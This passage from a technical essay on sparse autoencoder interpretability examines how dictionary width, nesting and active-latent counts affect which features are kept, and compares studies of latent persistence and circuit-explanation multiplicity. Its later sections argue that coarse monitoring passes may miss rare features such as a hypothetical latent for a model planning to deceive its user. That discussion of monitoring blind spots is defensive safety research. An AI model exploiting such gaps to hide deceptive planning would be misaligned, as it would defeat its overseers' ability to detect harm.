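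Their experimental results were better than the theorem requires. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Splitting reversed in one case, where a latent for the initial letter "a" became less accurate as width increased and then recovered in the widest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest, so some of the apparent effect of width may come from having too few active latents.

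These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Peng and colleagues measured how much of a small dictionary survives in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new. A large dictionary can keep most of a small one and also add and recombine concepts.

Both groups also counted two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is lenient. In the earlier toy case, the merged latent for "Lily", p + c, has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent p, so it would count as a match for "female word" even though it fires on only one name. Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when they fire instead of where they point, and found that 60% persisted for one model and 66% for the other. Their results may not carry over to the single-token activations that most SAEs read.

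If they do carry over, the case for nested tools is weaker in one respect, because researchers could transfer many labels between separately trained SAEs by matching latents.

### Comparing readings

In a nested SAE with fixed thresholds, the early latents give the same readings on an input at every level, so any difference between levels comes from the added latents. Comparing two inputs is harder. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether a set of active latents behaves like a list of properties. If it did, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" and extra ones for "yellow". The researchers built 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and then adding as many as five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

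Typically, 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results come from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 16k latents, but the pattern was broadly the same for models of up to 27 billion parameters and for SAEs with and without nesting. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, because if it were, nested SAEs should have lost noticeably fewer latents.

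The model may still be using some of the lost information. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun, around 80% of these had scores near zero at the layer where they disappeared, and few had strongly negative scores. An analyst who sees a latent vanish between two similar prompts therefore shouldn't conclude that the model has dropped the concept. The experiment varied the input but not the detail budget, so it doesn't measure what a shorter code loses. But it suggests that comparing whole lists of latents is risky at any level of detail.

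Agreement between levels of a nested SAE can also mislead, because a false pattern that comes from a latent in the first group will appear at every level. Two separately trained SAEs can share mistakes too, but agreement between them is better evidence because they don't share latents.

Steady improvement with more detail doesn't prove that a representation is good either. Matching pursuit's error is guaranteed never to rise as detail is added, but on artificial data Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it lowered its error by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

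### Picking the level that fits

With enough settings to choose from, an analyst may find one that supports almost any claim. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much of this freedom researchers have when they look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It tested how GPT-2 small works out who receives something, as in "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. About half produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

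Two combinations picked at random led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the second most common was that it came from late layers.

Circuit size is the closest thing to a detail budget in this study. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, disagreement fell to 27%. Fixing the level of detail would therefore remove much of an analyst's freedom, but not all of it. The study covers one model and one task, and it doesn't involve SAEs. It measures how much freedom analysts have to choose a convenient result, and they may use much less than that in practice.

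A sweep of fixed tools gives users this freedom too. Suppose a spurious pattern has a 5% chance of appearing in any one SAE, independently of the others. The chance that it appears in at least one of twelve SAEs is then 46%. It would probably be lower for twelve settings of a nested SAE, because they share latents. A fixed tool prevents this kind of selection only if analysts have just one. Otherwise, they need a rule, such as naming the level before looking at the data or reporting the result at every level. Reporting every level is easier with an adjustable tool.

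### What a coarse view leaves out

Nested training and sorting by mean squared strength both favour the latents that matter most on average, but a feature that matters for safety may be both rare and weak.

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 and an SAE leaves an error of 30 on every token, so its FVU is 0.30. One latent stands for commas and fires at strength 1 on one token in 20. Another stands for plans to deceive the user and fires at strength 5 on one token in 100,000. Both latents' directions are perpendicular to everything else.

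| Latent deleted | Increase in average error | New FVU | Error where the latent fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 1² ÷ 20 = 0.05 | 0.3005 | 31 |
| Deception | 5² ÷ 100,000 = 0.00025 | 0.3000025 | 55 |

By average error, the comma latent is 200 times as important as the deception latent. Deleting a thousand latents like the deception latent would raise the FVU only to 0.3025. Ranking latents by their effect on next-token loss would usually have the same weakness.

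Lowering the active count is less likely to lose rare features than narrowing the dictionary, because a cut to ten active latents still keeps the deception latent wherever it is among the ten strongest. A lower active count therefore seems safer for a coarse pass over many documents, at least for features that are strong when they appear. Weak features may be lost with either method.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, has the best measurements of how an SAE's width affects whether it has a latent for a rare concept. It trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for latents devoted to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE had an even chance of containing such a latent when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in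 use. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE would therefore need roughly a billion latents in use.

If the same rule held for Gemma Scope 2, a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would probably have its own latent in the 256k SAEs but not in the 16k or 64k ones. The rule might also hold roughly for prefixes, since nesting puts common concepts first, but nobody seems to have checked.

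Even very wide dictionaries have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The reconstruction may still contain the missing information. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an analyst would have to notice the combination, and a shorter list of latents makes that harder.

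Tests with known features also show how strongly SAEs favour common ones. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their artificial features equally common, the share that a TopK SAE recovered rose from 43% to 99.9%. Nesting shifted recovery slightly towards moderately common features, but nested SAEs missed some of the most common ones. Separate training runs may also learn rare features less reliably. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, found this link between frequency and reliability in artificial data, and the link got stronger as dictionaries grew.

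None of these studies measured safety-relevant features. An informal online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pairs some safety-related latents in the 1-million SAE with counterparts in the 34-million one. For example, it pairs a latent for making weapons or drugs in the smaller SAE with one for making drugs in the larger. Some dangerous topics are therefore common enough to appear in the narrowest of the three dictionaries, though a wider one may represent them differently. But these topics appear in ordinary text, and signs that a model is itself planning something harmful could be much rarer in the data used to train an SAE.

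No published work seems to measure where safety-relevant features disappear as a dictionary narrows, a prefix shortens or the active count falls. McDougall and colleagues list a broader version of this question as an open problem, asking how much SAEs miss that wider ones capture and how much it matters.

Until someone measures this, a coarse pass has the same weakness as a cascade, because a document that looks harmless at low detail is never examined more closely. Reconstruction error might give some warning that the coarse pass has missed something. Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 SAEs, and the larger has a latent for the phrase "make sure" that the smaller lacks. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises there, from 2.23 to 2.52, so about half of the smaller SAE's increase may be because these tokens are hard to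 reconstruct.

Another option is a fixed tool built for the purpose. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training SAEs on text from a single subject area, where the relevant concepts are more common, so that the SAEs can learn them without billions of latents. A designer could also keep chosen safety-related latents in every prefix, much as Martin-Linares and Ling do with their core of useful latents. Either approach requires knowing in advance what kind of danger to look for.
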